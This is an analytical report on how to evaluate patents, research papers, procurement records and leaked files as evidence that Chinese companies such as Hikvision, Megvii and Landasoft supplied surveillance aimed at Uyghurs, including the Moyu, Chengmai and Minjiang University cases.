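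In June 2019, Megvii applied for a patent on a method for correcting wrongly labelled faces in a database. The possible labels were "Han, Uighur, non-Han, non-Uighur and unknown". The label "non-Uighur" is only useful to someone who wants a yes-or-no answer about Uyghurs, which is how the Ministry of Public Security had framed the function in its 2017 draft. Engineers also need correct labels to train an ethnicity classifier. But the application describes a method, so it cannot show that Megvii had a database of Uyghur faces to correct.

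In their filings, Alibaba and the search company Baidu mentioned classifying people by ethnicity but did not name the Uyghurs. Biometric Update's *Huawei, Megvii, SenseTime patents describing biometric ethnicity detection, tracking revealed* adds two smaller firms, Intellifusion and SensingTech, to the companies that had referred to ethnicity analysis or to Uyghurs.

None of these news reports identified which part of each document contained the wording. In all three filings that name Uyghurs, it reads like part of the description rather than the claims. Huawei's was a list of what an attribute "can include", Megvii offered its labels as an example, and SenseTime's bearded man in sunglasses is far too specific for a useful claim. If the wording is only description, the filings are weaker evidence than the coverage suggested. Asher-Schapiro wrote that Chinese technology companies had registered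 patents for "tools that can detect, track and monitor Uighurs", but at least one of the documents was still an application, and the companies had probably sought protection for general methods.

The choice of Uyghurs as the example in these patent filings still needs an explanation. A lawyer who just wanted a second ethnic group to list beside the Han could have picked the Zhuang, China's largest minority. The writers may have chosen Uyghurs because software can more easily tell them from Han people by appearance, or because they knew which group the police asked about. Both explanations imply that someone had thought about how the label would work in practice. The New York Times had reported that Chinese police were screening for Uyghurs before Megvii and SenseTime filed, so neither company could say that nobody had raised the problem.

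### The companies' replies

Huawei told the BBC that identifying race "was never part of the research-and-development project" and should never have become part of the patent application. That is believable for an invention about posture, but harder to believe of the company as a whole, since its executive Kenneth Fredriksen admitted to such tests and patents later that month.

Megvii said that the wording of its patent application was "open to misunderstanding" and that the company "has not developed" ethnic-labelling products. The Huawei test report contradicts the second statement. Megvii also admitted that it had "lacked appropriate control" of its marketing, sales and operations materials. But companies normally have their inventors and a patent specialist prepare patent applications, so a stray phrase from the sales department is an unlikely explanation. Megvii had just applied to list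 its shares in Shanghai, so it had a strong interest in closing the matter quickly.

SenseTime called the references "regrettable" and said the filing predated its code of ethics, which it had begun developing in mid-2019. It filed in July 2019, so the excuse works only if the code was still unfinished then. Megvii defended a second filing in nearly the same way, according to Biometric Update. An ethics code may explain why a company would write differently later, but a company that uses this defence in effect admits that nobody there had objected before.

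Baidu gave the best legal answer, which was that the passage in its patent was an example of what an attribute-recognition model is and did not represent how it expected to implement the invention. That is a fair account of what a patent's description is for. Alibaba replied that it "never intended" its technology to target specific ethnic groups. This would be equally hard to refute from the patent alone, but Alibaba had offered customers Uyghur detection by name in its cloud guide.

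Two outside observers thought the filings reflected police demand. Charles Rollet, an IPVM researcher, told Asher-Schapiro that any Chinese face-recognition company with police customers would have "this kind of Uighur-detecting analytics". Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch told the BBC that companies selling surveillance systems to the police would have to meet police requirements, including ethnicity detection. Both put it too strongly, since not every police buyer asks for the function. But police demand is a good explanation of why several competing companies used the same example.

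### Promises to amend

Huawei said it would ask the Chinese patent office for permission to delete the reference to Uyghurs. Megvii promised to withdraw its application, and The Next Web's *Surveillance group exposes disturbing Huawei patent for AI-powered Uighur detection* (2021) reported that SenseTime would update its filing "at the next available opportunity on record". SenseTime's wording may be accurate, though it sounds evasive. Chinese applicants can amend on their own initiative only at certain stages of examination, and after a grant they can generally change only the claims.

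It remains unclear whether any of the three companies kept its promise. Biometric Update, citing the BBC, reported that Huawei had already asked the patent office for permission, but the BBC had reported only that Huawei planned to ask. Anyone with the application number can check the office's register for a withdrawal. To find an amendment, they would have to compare the published application with the granted patent, if there is one. In either case, the original version should stay in the public databases.

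These promises would also do little for Uyghurs. If Huawei's claims cover any attribute of a pedestrian, they cover ethnicity with or without the example. If Megvii withdrew its application, it would give up its exclusive right to the method, and other companies could use it freely. The changes would protect the companies' reputations and perhaps show that they now considered the wording unacceptable.

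The original text shows only that, by the filing date, someone working on the invention had thought of applying it to Uyghurs and the company had put its name to the document. That makes it hard for the company to say later that the use had never occurred to it, although courts and sanctions bodies differ on how much knowledge they require. The filing does not show that the company built the function, sold it or had a customer for it. A lack of such filings does not clear a company either, and since January 2021 every Chinese surveillance company has had a reason to leave out the word "Uyghur".

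### From research papers to companies

Research papers can be better evidence of capability than patents, because the authors usually test their software and report how often it was right. But the authors often work at a university or a state institute, so an investigator still has to connect the paper to a vendor. The authors' employers, the funders, the source of the photographs and any later work by the same people can help make that connection.

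*Multi-attribute Learning for Pedestrian Attribute Recognition in Surveillance Scenarios* (Li and Huang, 2015) is about recognising pedestrians' attributes in surveillance footage. Kaiqi Huang was also an inventor on the patent that Huawei co-owns with the Institute of Automation, so at least one researcher connects this work to a major vendor's patent. The patent's abstract does not mention ethnicity.

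Investigators can easily read too much into such connections. Trea's *Kaiqi HUANG*, a list of patents under that name, includes a 2013 Samsung patent that may belong to someone else with the same name. It also includes a 2023 Huawei application on skin colour detection. That method could serve a phone camera or a make-up app as easily as surveillance, and only the application's claims and description would show its intended use. Nothing in the list ties Huang to the July 2018 filing that named Uyghurs. The news reports identified Huawei's partner in that filing only as the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which has more than 100 institutes.

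In *Eyes Wide Open*, a Hoover Institution study, Stoff and Tiffert (2021) examined the whole institute. They combined more than 1,200 bibliographic records of Chinese- and English-language scientific papers from 2014 to 2020 with research on the institute's laboratories, projects and affiliated companies. Some of the institute's researchers had co-written papers with bodies under the Ministry of Public Security or the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force, or had worked on projects these bodies funded. One division analysed video for "abnormal behavior detection to serve the needs of public security".

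At least five companies that had grown directly out of the institute's research were supplying surveillance products or services to the police and their contractors. This is the most useful finding for a case against a vendor because it connects the laboratory to companies with police customers, while the co-authored papers only show that the researchers knew the police were interested.

Stoff and Tiffert found most of the troubling partnerships in Chinese-language sources and suspected that the institute was hiding them from foreigners. That may be right, although many organisations write different web pages for different audiences. An investigator who reads only English would have missed these partnerships. The online biographies of Tan Tieniu, a senior leader of the institute, similarly omitted his links with several companies that make surveillance technology for the police. The US Treasury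 has sanctioned Tan, but for his role as an official in Hong Kong, so the sanction isn't evidence about his research.

The study has limits as evidence against any particular company. Stoff and Tiffert did not assess how well the technology worked or whether it was ready for use, and research on recognising faces, irises or gait is not research on ethnicity. The institute had also collaborated with Microsoft, Intel, IBM, Dell and GE, and worked on projects funded by the US government. A joint paper is not enough to make a partner responsible for police surveillance, since by that standard all of them would be responsible. An investigator needs to know what each partner contributed and whether it could have known about the police connection at the time.

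### Photographs and retractions

A dataset of minority faces may be the most revealing part of a research paper. An investigator can ask where the researchers got the pictures. Photographs of student volunteers would suggest an academic project, while identity-card photographs or police camera images would suggest that the authorities helped, because researchers could hardly get them otherwise. If a vendor later trains its product on the same pictures, the dataset connects the vendor to whoever supplied them.

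Stoff and Tiffert recommend that universities check where biometric data came from and whether people consented to its use. They point out that ethics reviews usually cover only research with human subjects, so a project that uses only existing images may never receive one.

When a journal retracts a paper, it withdraws its endorsement and marks the paper as retracted. The reason for the retraction determines how useful the paper still is as evidence. If the authors made up their results, the paper is no longer good evidence that the software worked. If the people in the photographs had not consented, the technical result may still stand, and the retraction notice becomes evidence of how the authors treated them. Retraction does not stop others from using the method, since other researchers may already have copied it.

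### The 2025 *Nature* study

Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues studied the path from research papers to patents in computer vision, the field of software that interprets images. Their study, published in *Nature* in June 2025, analysed more than 19,000 papers and more than 23,000 patents. In a random sample of 100 papers and 100 patents, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents involved extracting data about humans, according to Nature Asia (2025). Kalluri told 404 Media, for its article *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings* about an earlier version of the study, that the team had read and labelled these 200 documents by hand.

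With samples of 100, the true shares are probably between 83% and 94% for papers and between 78% and 91% for patents. Even at the low end of these ranges, work on humans is normal in the field.

LatestLY's *5-fold surge in research linked to surveillance-enabling patents, study finds* (2025) reports a fivefold increase in the research that feeds into patents enabling surveillance. Computer vision as a whole grew enormously over the same decades, so the number of such papers would have risen even if their share of the field had stayed the same.

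"Data about humans" is a broad category that covers software for helping cars avoid pedestrians and software for helping police follow people. Scimex, a science news service, claimed in the headline of *Big Brother IS watching you!* that most computer-vision research "is for spying on people", which goes well beyond the finding. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Wake up call for AI* (2025) more carefully described patents that "can be used" in surveillance technologies.

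The study also provides little evidence about any individual researcher or company. Kalluri and colleagues linked a paper to a patent when the patent cited the paper. The researchers may not know about the citation, and an examiner may have added it without the company's involvement. If a surveillance vendor's patent cites a paper on ethnicity recognition, an investigator has reason to read both, but the citation doesn't prove that the vendor used the paper's method.

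The researchers found that authors often call people "objects", which makes it harder to see that the work concerns surveillance. The first claim in Huawei's application by Yao and colleagues, for example, describes an image that contains "an object". A search for "Uyghur" or even "person" would miss claims worded this way. To find more than the carelessly worded filings, investigators have to start from the companies that sell to police, go through their applications one by one, and check whether an "attribute" of an "object" could mean a person's ethnicity.

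## Procurement records

Procurement records name customers, which patents and research papers rarely do, because Chinese public bodies advertise much of what they buy. Many post their notices on the Chinese Government Procurement Network, a state website with records going back to 2001. These notices are the main public evidence of supply, linking a vendor to the police bureau or university that wanted its product. They are easy to misread because one purchase produces several documents, each supporting a different claim about the vendor.

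### From budget to acceptance

ChinaFile found that local governments do most of the buying, under surveillance campaigns that Beijing sets. Their budgets show how much they wanted a system but seldom mention a vendor. An exception was Moyu, a county in southern Xinjiang that Uyghurs call Karakax. According to *Chinese firms cash in on Xinjiang's growing police state*, a report by the news agency AFP, the county spent more than a billion yuan on public security in the first ten months of 2017, over three times its total revenue. It offered Hikvision an annual return of 8% on a surveillance project and hoped to pay with traffic fines from the new cameras. A vendor on those terms has a financial stake in the system for years after installing it, so it cannot easily claim that its involvement ended with the sale.

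The tender is usually the most informative document, because the buyer has to tell bidders what to supply, and some tenders have several hundred pages of attachments. Healy (2021) quoted a few to the Uyghur Tribunal. One required a face-recognition system for the southern city of Yulin to distinguish Uyghurs from Han, and another required a system in Gansu to label every captured face automatically by age, sex and ethnicity "(Han and Uyghur)". Not all the buyers were police forces. In IPVM's list of 12 such projects, the buyer in Yulin is a court, and a project in Qingdao is for a unit of the People's Armed Police.

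Investigators need to check lists like this against the original records. IPVM's list gives the police of Jingbian, a county in the northern province of Shaanxi, as the buyer for a housing project in Suqian, hundreds of kilometres away in Jiangsu. The list also includes a separate purchase by the Jingbian police, so the Suqian entry is probably a copying error.

A tender is mainly evidence about the buyer. It points to a vendor only if it names a product or describes one unmistakably. If the technical requirements match one company's data sheet line by line, the company may have helped draft them, or an official may have copied its brochure. The match gives investigators a lead, but it doesn't establish that the company supplied the system.

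Buyers sometimes skip competitive bidding and have to explain why only one company will do. *Hikvision, Xinjiang, Uyghurs & Human Rights Abuses*, Healy's 2022 white paper for IPVM, describes such a tender from the Aksu region, issued by a regiment of the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a paramilitary organisation that runs farms, companies and whole cities. Officials justified choosing Hikvision by writing that most county and city "stability maintenance" command centres in Xinjiang already used its platform. Official statements about a vendor's share of police command centres are rare, but officials who want to avoid a competition have a motive to exaggerate, so the claim needs support from other records.

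A bid is a company's offer to meet a tender. In January 2022, the counter-terrorism department of the Hangzhou police asked for a system to watch several groups, including Uyghur university students. Four integrators competed, and a firm called China Oly won. IPVM's *Uyghur Students Targeted In PRC Police "Anti-Terrorism" Project* compared the tender with the bid and found that China Oly had copied the tender's wording, including its warnings of "abnormal behaviors" by the students. China Oly had also priced the part covering these students separately, at 164,000 yuan (about $23,000). It therefore knew what it was selling. But its two-page bid named no hardware or software, so it does not identify any vendor that supplied China Oly. The system may not have included an ethnicity classifier, since the police could get the students' ethnicity from university data.

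The list of bidders can also show which companies make the equipment and which only assemble it. Hikvision won a camera project in Shanghe County, in eastern China, against three integrators, according to Biometric Update's *Hikvision to deploy 1900 cameras with face biometrics*. If one of them had won, Hikvision's name might have appeared only in an equipment list, or not at all.

The award notice names the winner and often the price, but it doesn't show that the company delivered. Dahua won a large project in Yarkant, a Xinjiang county with a history of ethnic unrest. IPVM's *Evidence of Dahua's Involvement In Xinjiang Surveillance* cites a quarterly report in which Dahua wrote that a government crackdown on debt had temporarily halted the work when the project was "already halfway built". At that point, at least, the full value of the award would have overstated the equipment in use.

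The signed contract specifies what the winning bidder must deliver, often with model numbers, quantities and dates. It is the best document for linking a manufacturer to a project that an integrator won. The acceptance report comes closest to showing that a function reached the customer, but it records a check on one day and cannot show how officers used the system afterwards.

Interviews can sometimes fill gaps in procurement records. *China harvests masses of data on Western targets* (2022), a Washington Post investigation published in Stars and Stripes, drew on bidding documents for software that collects data from Twitter and Facebook. The reporters could not see the data, so they spoke to four people in Beijing directly involved in such work.

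China's Government Procurement Law requires public buyers to keep bids, contracts and proof of acceptance for at least 15 years. These records should therefore exist even where nobody outside the government can see them.

### The large searches

A single tender may be atypical, so researchers have collected procurement records in bulk to find out how common a requirement is and which companies repeatedly win contracts.

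According to ChinaFile, each of the 76,375 notices in Batke and Ohlberg's collection had to contain a surveillance term, such as "facial recognition camera", and the buyer had to be a police bureau or another body responsible for monitoring the public. The collection counts some purchases several times, because the first notice, a later amendment and the award can each appear separately. For some questions the researchers therefore used a smaller set of 22,061 award notices, which is also better for identifying vendors. But this set leaves out purchases that fell through and those whose award was never posted.

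Only about 7,000 of the 76,375 notices came with attachments, which contain most of the technical requirements. Even if a search of the whole collection finds few mentions of Uyghurs, ethnic-targeting requirements may not be rare, because most of the notices have too little detail to mention them.

Kondi's team at C4ADS used a list of 165 Chinese terms, including "facial recognition", "biometrics" and "big data", and flagged only records that contained at least two of them. The reason, quoted in Introvigne's *The Paper Trail of Repression* (2026), is that a single term may turn up in a purchase unrelated to surveillance. "Big data" could appear in a tender for a university course, and "facial recognition" in one for an office door. The rule misses any surveillance tender that uses only one of the terms, and it still flags a tender from a school that wants a face-recognition gate and a "big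 data" display for its attendance figures. Researchers can measure both kinds of error by reading a random sample of flagged and unflagged records.

Police bureaus were the buyers in 55 of the 368 contracts the rule flagged in Xinjiang, or 15%. Kondi describes police bureaus as the main buyers across the four regions. Both statements can be true if many different kinds of bodies signed the other 313 contracts, or if the police contracts were larger. But an investigator who looked only at police purchases in Xinjiang would have missed more than four-fifths of the flagged contracts. The 368 contracts cover digital surveillance of every kind, so the total does not show how many buyers wanted Uyghur detection.

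The suppliers with the most flagged contracts in Xinjiang were Xinjiang Zhixiang Technology with 14, the regional branch of the phone company China Mobile with 10, and CCS Public Information Industry with seven. None of them is a well-known camera maker. Together they held 31 of the 368 contracts, about 8%, so the business is spread over many sellers.

Tatlow and Feng list how many records C4ADS reviewed in each place:

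| Place | Records | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 5,880 | Dec. 2019 – April 2025 |
| Inner Mongolia | 165,940 | Dec. 2013 – Jan. 2026 |
| Tibet | 41,729 | July 2019 – June 2025 |
| Xinjiang | 112,077 | Sept. 2020 – April 2025 |
| Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps | 21,572 | June 2022 – April 2025 |

The study gives the total as 346,298, but these figures add up to 347,198, so one of the numbers must be wrong. C4ADS's summary of the study gives no total, so "more than 346,000" is the safest way to cite it. The difference of 900 records is too small to affect any of the findings.

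The regional totals cover different periods. Inner Mongolia has the most records, but they span 12 years, or about 14,000 records a year. Xinjiang's span less than five years, or about 24,000 a year. C4ADS calls comparisons between regions "indicative rather than definitive". The Xinjiang records begin in September 2020, after the authorities had built most of the camps and police outposts, so they cannot include the large contracts of 2017.

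### Moyu County

In 2017 Hikvision won five surveillance projects in Xinjiang worth 1.86 billion yuan (about $275 million) in total. The smallest, a $46 million contract in Moyu, has become the best known. The Financial Times reported on its tender, which IPVM reviewed, and Biometric Update's *Hikvision providing nearly one thousand facial recognition cameras* then covered the project in 2018. The tender required face-recognition cameras at the entrances of 967 mosques. According to Healy, the project also included a county-wide network of about 35,000 cameras and equipment for delivering sermons to the mosques by video.

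IPVM reported in 2021 that the same tender included six panoramic cameras for a re-education camp. The tender described the county as 97% Uyghur, with a "strong religious atmosphere" that called for "prevention and control". The Intercept's *Leaked Tape Reveals How Spy Camera Firm Used Ex-U.S. Official* (2023) quotes nearly the same description from what it calls a Hikvision contract. If that is the signed contract, Hikvision signed a document containing the description; if it is another copy of the tender, Hikvision still bid on the basis of it.

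The Moyu requirements in these reports do not include an ethnicity classifier. The police did not need one to target Uyghurs, because almost everyone in the county is Uyghur and the police chose whom to watch by where they put the cameras, such as at mosques. The Moyu papers are therefore strong evidence that Hikvision knew which people its cameras would record, but only weak evidence that it could detect ethnicity.

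Procurement records are also strong evidence of supply, because the buyer's and vendor's documents agree. Hikvision's financial reports list the five projects, which the company agreed to build and then operate for 11 to 21 years. In Moyu, its term runs until 2035. These operating commitments undermine Hikvision's description of itself as a mere product supplier.

"Operate" could still mean watching the screens and reporting worshippers to the police, or it could mean the much more limited role of repairing the cameras and keeping the servers running. Pierre-Richard Prosper, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues whom Hikvision hired in 2019 to review the five projects, described the command centres as data hubs where government officials passed on the information. His description would be consistent with the more limited role. The tender alone cannot show which role the company had,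 but a staffing plan or service manual from one of the centres would help.

Prosper's team received about 15,000 pages and read roughly 5,000 of them "line by line". Hikvision published one sentence of the team's conclusions, which was that the company had not entered the projects with intent to "knowingly engage in human rights abuses". In March 2023, Prosper told a Hikvision conference in Sydney that the Moyu project was "the most concerning on paper". Axios' *Hikvision internal review found contracts targeted Uyghurs* (2023) and The Intercept reported the remarks from a recording. Prosper was concerned that the contract's language identified Uyghurs as a group, along with terrorism and religious facilities.

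The published sentence and the remarks don't contradict each other, because the sentence concerns what Hikvision intended and the remarks concern what was in the documents it signed. A company can sign such documents without wishing anyone harm, but it cannot then claim it had no way of knowing whom the police meant to watch. Prosper's explanation was that Chinese companies had heard about terrorism but not about foreign complaints of abuse, which he called "a blind spot". This might explain why Hikvision signed in 2017, but it is a poor explanation for why the company continued after 2019, when it wrote that it had read every report on the abuses seriously.

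### Chengmai County

Unlike the Moyu papers, the Chengmai contract of December 2022 names a Hikvision product with a Uyghur label. The signed, 85-page contract is from a county on the southern island of Hainan and covers about $6 million of hardware and software, including servers with Nvidia chips. The Uyghur detection was part of a "Standard Configuration", according to the IPVM specialist cited by The China Project.

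If that phrase describes Hikvision's product, every copy of the software came with the Uyghur label, and Hikvision cannot say that one customer insisted on it. But the phrase could also mean only that the county ordered the ordinary package with no extras. The three labels ("unknown", "non-minority" and "Uyghur") make the first meaning more likely. Hainan's largest minority is the Li, who number more than a million, and the software had no label for them. An official who drew up a list for Hainan is unlikely to have left them out, so the labels probably came from the vendor or from a national template.

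Hikvision says it removed the function in 2018, four years before the contract. One innocent explanation would be that somebody copied an old Hikvision data sheet into the contract and the software the county received no longer had the label. An investigator can test this by checking when Hikvision first released the model. If it came out after 2018, an old data sheet cannot be the explanation. Anyone searching for the model should try two spellings, because Biometric Update's *More reports that Hikvision, Nvidia still involved in China ethnic surveillance* prints it as DS-1F0100-AI, with the digit 1, and the news site Candid.Technology prints it as DS-IF0100-AI, with the letter I.

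News reports disagreed about who sold the system. Vumetric's *Hikvision, Nvidia named in contract for 'Uyghur detection'* (2023) described a contract between Hikvision and the Chinese government, and Turkistan Times carried the claim that the government had paid Hikvision $6 million. The China Project later corrected its article to say that the contract specified Hikvision products but the county had not awarded it directly to Hikvision. IPVM's later summary, *Hikvision Uyghur Detection Investigated By The China Project*, refers more carefully to a government contract "specifying the analytics".

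According to the correction, another company stood between Hikvision and the county, so Hikvision's share of the $6 million was presumably smaller than the whole. The contract is still good evidence that Hikvision's product specifications included the function, but it is weaker evidence that Hikvision knew where this copy was going. Integrators in China often attach a letter of authorisation from the manufacturer to their bids, and such a letter for Chengmai would show that Hikvision knew about the project.

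If the supplier delivered the system, the county should also have an acceptance report, which could show whether the Uyghur label was in the software when it arrived.

### Minjiang University

In mid-2022, Hikvision won the first phase of a $9 million "smart campus" project at Minjiang University, a public university in Fuzhou, China, according to Biometric Update's *Chinese biometric surveillance developers Nuctech, Hikvision under scrutiny again*. In November 2023, IPVM reported that the tender had asked for alerts about ethnic minority students in the "fasting month". Nury Turkel, a Uyghur member of the US Commission on International Religious Freedom, told IPVM that the Chinese term refers to Ramadan, so the alerts would probably have concerned Muslim students from several groups, not only Uyghurs. *Hikvision Wins Project Requiring Ramadan Alerts Against Minorities* (2023), published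 by the Uyghur Human Rights Project, an advocacy group in Washington, reprints his comments.

Mendoza (2023) reported that the system was meant to infer fasting from students' dining records. This would be technically simple, because a student who normally pays for lunch in the canteen and stops for a month stands out in the payment data, and the university can look up the student's ethnicity in its own files. The system would not need a camera or an ethnicity classifier.

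Hikvision replied within a day of IPVM's inquiry. In its *Partner Letter* (2023), dated 10 November, Hikvision confirmed that one of its subsidiaries was the general contractor. It wrote that the subsidiary and the university had considered during tendering how the features conflicted with human rights principles. As a result, it said, the features "were not included in the list of requests", and nobody on the project had developed or deployed them.

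The letter and the tender can both be accurate, because a buyer may ask for a feature in a tender and drop it before anyone builds it. The fasting alerts were in the tender, which is itself a list of requests, so Hikvision must mean some later list. But it did not name that document or give a date for the decision.

If the university dropped the alerts before choosing a winner, it should have told all the bidders, and it may have published an amendment. ChinaFile's collection includes notices of this kind. If the university and the vendor dropped them after the award, their contract departed from the tender. Chinese bidding law requires the contract to follow the tender and the winning bid, so there is probably some written record of the change.

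The signed contract's list of functions would settle the matter. If the list omits the fasting alerts, Hikvision's account is right on the main point. If it includes them, the acceptance report would show whether the subsidiary delivered them. The university and the subsidiary should both have these papers, and Hikvision could have attached the relevant page to its letter.

The tender is strong evidence against the university, which wanted to know which students were fasting. But without the contract, it does not prove that Hikvision built the alerts. Mendoza's report that Hikvision had won a contract to develop such technology goes a little too far, though it included the company's denial.

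The letter also claimed, much more broadly, that no Hikvision product offers ethnic minority recognition or analysis. This claim deserves little weight. Less than three weeks earlier, on 24 October 2023, *Hikvision allegedly deploys "ethnic minority" detecting video surveillance technology* (Rollet and Kashga, 2023) had described a live Hikvision programming guide that included the field "are they an ethnic minority". Hikvision deleted the evidence when IPVM asked about it. Hikvision could still be right about the one university, but its word alone is not enough to establish that.

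Even if everything the letter says about Minjiang is true, it helps prove knowledge. Hikvision acknowledged that its subsidiary had read the request and recognised a conflict with human rights before the project went ahead. It then worked as general contractor for the same customer. Louisa Greve of UHRP asked why a company would consider doing business with such a university. Hikvision could answer that it persuaded the customer to give up a harmful feature, as human rights advocates usually ask vendors to do. That would be a good answer if Hikvision produced the contract.

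### Missing and misleading records

All three cases depend on published documents, and many documents are never published. Kondi warns that the authorities may withhold their most sensitive contracts, and Healy could not obtain tender documents for most of the surveillance projects in Xinjiang. ChinaFile's collection has only 176 notices from Xinjiang, or 0.2% of the total, although nearly 2% of China's population lives there and the region was building surveillance systems faster than almost anywhere else. Batke and Ohlberg think that officials probably deleted some notices after news reports about them. Some provinces also post notices more diligently than others, so a high count may only reflect diligent posting. A vendor with no published awards in Xinjiang may still have won contracts there.

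Keyword searches return irrelevant notices and miss relevant ones. The Chinese term *ping'an* is part of the name of the "Safe Cities" surveillance programme, but it also means "peaceful" and occurs in many place names. ChinaFile kept the term in its main search to avoid missing relevant notices. For its budget studies, it replaced the term with five longer phrases, such as the Chinese for "safe campus".

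Buyers can also describe an ethnic alarm without using the word "Uyghur". One phrase that Tatlow and Feng take from the C4ADS study is "Identification of Non-Han Persons Including an Independent Alarm". A search for "Uyghur" would miss it, although the alarm would cover Uyghurs and every other minority.

Resellers are the biggest obstacle to building a case against a particular vendor. Kondi found that the projects rely largely on domestic distributors, especially the three big telecommunications companies. *Digital Surveillance in Tibet* (Namgyal, 2026) is a study of procurement records devoted to two of them, China Mobile and China Telecom. China Telecom's Xinjiang subsidiary has active contracts with the Production and Construction Corps, according to C4ADS (2026). When a phone company wins a camera project, the award notice may name only that company, and the camera maker appears in the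 equipment list, if the buyer published one.

A vendor's name may not appear in procurement records if it works through subsidiaries. Hikvision ran its Xinjiang projects through local companies, and the US government put five of them on the Entity List in March 2023. One is called Moyu Haishi Electronic Technology, so a search for "Hikvision" would not find it. The Intercept noticed that the places in the five companies' names matched the locations of Hikvision's five police projects. Investigators can confirm such connections in China's company register, which lists shareholders.

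Public access is getting worse. When IPVM published the Chengmai contract in 2023, it wrote that China had "sharply restricted access" to such documents. IPVM's links to sources on Dahua's Xinjiang projects no longer work. Hikvision disclosed its five Xinjiang projects in its annual reports for four years, then left them out of the report for 2022.

Copies of tenders sometimes survive because commercial websites in China republish them for companies looking for business. Healy's source for the tender in Pishan, another of Hikvision's five projects, is a page from one of these sites that the Internet Archive saved in December 2018.

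## Leaked documents and how they are authenticated

Procurement records usually end when the customer accepts delivery. Leaked files can reveal more because employees and police officers wrote them for one another. They include emails about faults, design documents and data from the running system, and may show what a vendor's staff knew, how a system worked, and whether officers used it on real people. But most leaks come from anonymous sources who may have stolen the files, so investigators have to establish that the material is genuine before they rely on it.

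### The Associated Press investigation

AP's 2025 investigation took three years. The investigation won the 2026 Pulitzer Prize for International Reporting, according to *Digital Rights Report* (2026), a bulletin from the advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC). AP described its sources and checks in a separate article, *How the AP uncovered US big tech's role* (Kang, 2025).

AP's investigation started with more than 20,000 internal emails and a large database from Landasoft. Yael Grauer, a freelance journalist, obtained them from an intermediary who feared retribution and declined to be identified. AP also received thousands of pages of classified blueprints and accounting ledgers from Huadi, a state-owned military contractor that had worked with IBM on China's national policing network. A whistleblower took these out of China and an intermediary passed them to AP; both asked for anonymity.

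Reporters checked the Landasoft material by searching for the phone numbers in it and comparing its contents with public information. Chinese corporate records confirmed that Landasoft had been a reseller of i2, a police analysis program that IBM bought in 2011. A forger could pass both checks by copying real phone numbers from a company's website and reading the same corporate records, although doing this consistently across 20,000 emails would be a lot of work.

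According to the emails, Landasoft registered accounts with Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure in 2018. Both companies played down the accounts but confirmed that Landasoft had used their services. Their replies were better evidence that the emails were authentic, because cloud accounts are not normally public and a forger would have had to guess that Landasoft had them.

Three outside experts judged the classified papers authentic. One of them, Conor Healy of IPVM, called it "effectively inconceivable" that they were not legitimate and said they were consistent with hundreds of government documents Healy had reviewed. Kang does not name the other two or report that any of the three examined the Landasoft emails. Their judgment therefore supports the case about Huadi and its American partner more than the case about Landasoft.

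AP interviewed dozens of current and former executives, officials, officers and engineers from China. Most spoke anonymously, so readers cannot check their accounts. But if a former official's account and an email from an unrelated source describe the same function, it is unlikely that both were fabricated.

### Landasoft's software in Xinjiang

Landasoft sold i2 to Xinjiang police for years before developing a similar program of its own. Nureli Abliz, then an engineer for the Xinjiang government, saw the company promoting it at a closed exhibition in April 2015. That autumn Landasoft signed contracts with the Xinjiang police, according to the emails. In one of them, a Landasoft project manager wrote, "The platform is developed based on i2."

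Kang reconstructed how the system worked from internal documents, a leaked copy of the software and interviews with 16 former police officers, officials and engineers from Xinjiang. The software used information from a central police database to compile a dossier on each resident, with tags such as "went on pilgrimage" or "studied abroad". Administrators then questioned people, calculated their risk scores and decided whom to detain. The software also alerted police when someone they had flagged did something suspicious, such as going out at night.

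On the 100-point scale that administrators often used, people lost points for being between 15 and 55 years old, having a beard, or being Uyghur. If each deduction were ten points, a bearded Uyghur man of 30 would score 70 before anyone had looked at what he had done, while a bearded Han man of the same age would score 80. If the cutoff between low and medium risk were 75, the Uyghur man would be rated medium risk and the Han man low risk, purely because of ethnicity.

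It is less clear whether Landasoft's software or the administrators made that deduction. If the software did, the company built ethnic discrimination into its product, whereas if the administrators did, Landasoft supplied the tags and the government added the ethnic penalty. AP's published account fits the second possibility better, because it describes the administrators as computing the scores. Someone with the leaked copy of the software could check whether it has a score field with a rule for ethnicity.

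The emails are more damaging evidence of what Landasoft knew. In some, engineers were hurrying to fix a software bug so that hundreds of people the system had categorised as high-risk could be released. Kang doesn't make clear whether these people were in custody or only needed to come off a list. Either way, the engineers knew their software's labels had consequences for people, and they were still maintaining it. A vendor in that position cannot plausibly say that it sold a general-purpose database and didn't know what the police did with it.

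AP also reported that the IJOP flagged 24,412 people as suspicious in one week of 2017, and that the authorities detained most of them. That number had already appeared in the China Cables, government documents leaked in 2019, so it isn't new evidence from Landasoft.

Landasoft did not reply to AP's repeated requests for comment. It was not the only company behind the IJOP. Human Rights Watch traced the platform's police app to a subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defence company, so a fault or category in the IJOP may not be Landasoft's work.

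### The Ürümqi police database

In January 2021, The Intercept's *Revealed* described a 52-gigabyte police database from Ürümqi, the capital of Xinjiang, with close to 250 million rows. It held records of more than two million checkpoint stops over two years, about 11 million text messages, and police reports. Landasoft had developed the reporting tool that produced the database, and the underlying software appeared to be a Landasoft product called iTap.

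The database is better evidence of use than any tender, because it contains the results of police work. In one week, officers in one precinct searched 2,057 people's phones, ran face recognition on 935 people, and recorded "No suspects." In another case, the IJOP ordered an investigation of a group on the messaging app WeChat whose members included more than 200 "ethnic-language people". Police rounded up one Uyghur man who had never heard of the group. They wrote that they did not suspect him, but still confiscated his phone and had the neighbourhood monitor him.

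The database also contains a marker, "iXvWZREN", for finding Uyghurs, which groups them with terrorists and former convicts. It has no marker for Han. The last letters probably abbreviate *Weizu ren*, Chinese for "Uyghur person". The marker does the same job as the Uyghur label in a camera's software but needs no ethnicity classifier. The Intercept does not say who wrote the marker. If it belongs to Landasoft's reporting tool, the company's programmers probably wrote it, but the police could have added it to their own database.

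The Intercept showed the material to Darren Byler, an anthropologist who studies surveillance in Xinjiang, and to other specialists. It could also compare the police notes with outside records. In an October 2017 note, officers recorded that Feng Siyu, a translator at Xinjiang University, had "foreign obscure software" on her phone. The Xinjiang Victims Database, a website that documents detentions, tracks her imprisonment, which is believed to have begun with a two-year sentence in February 2018.

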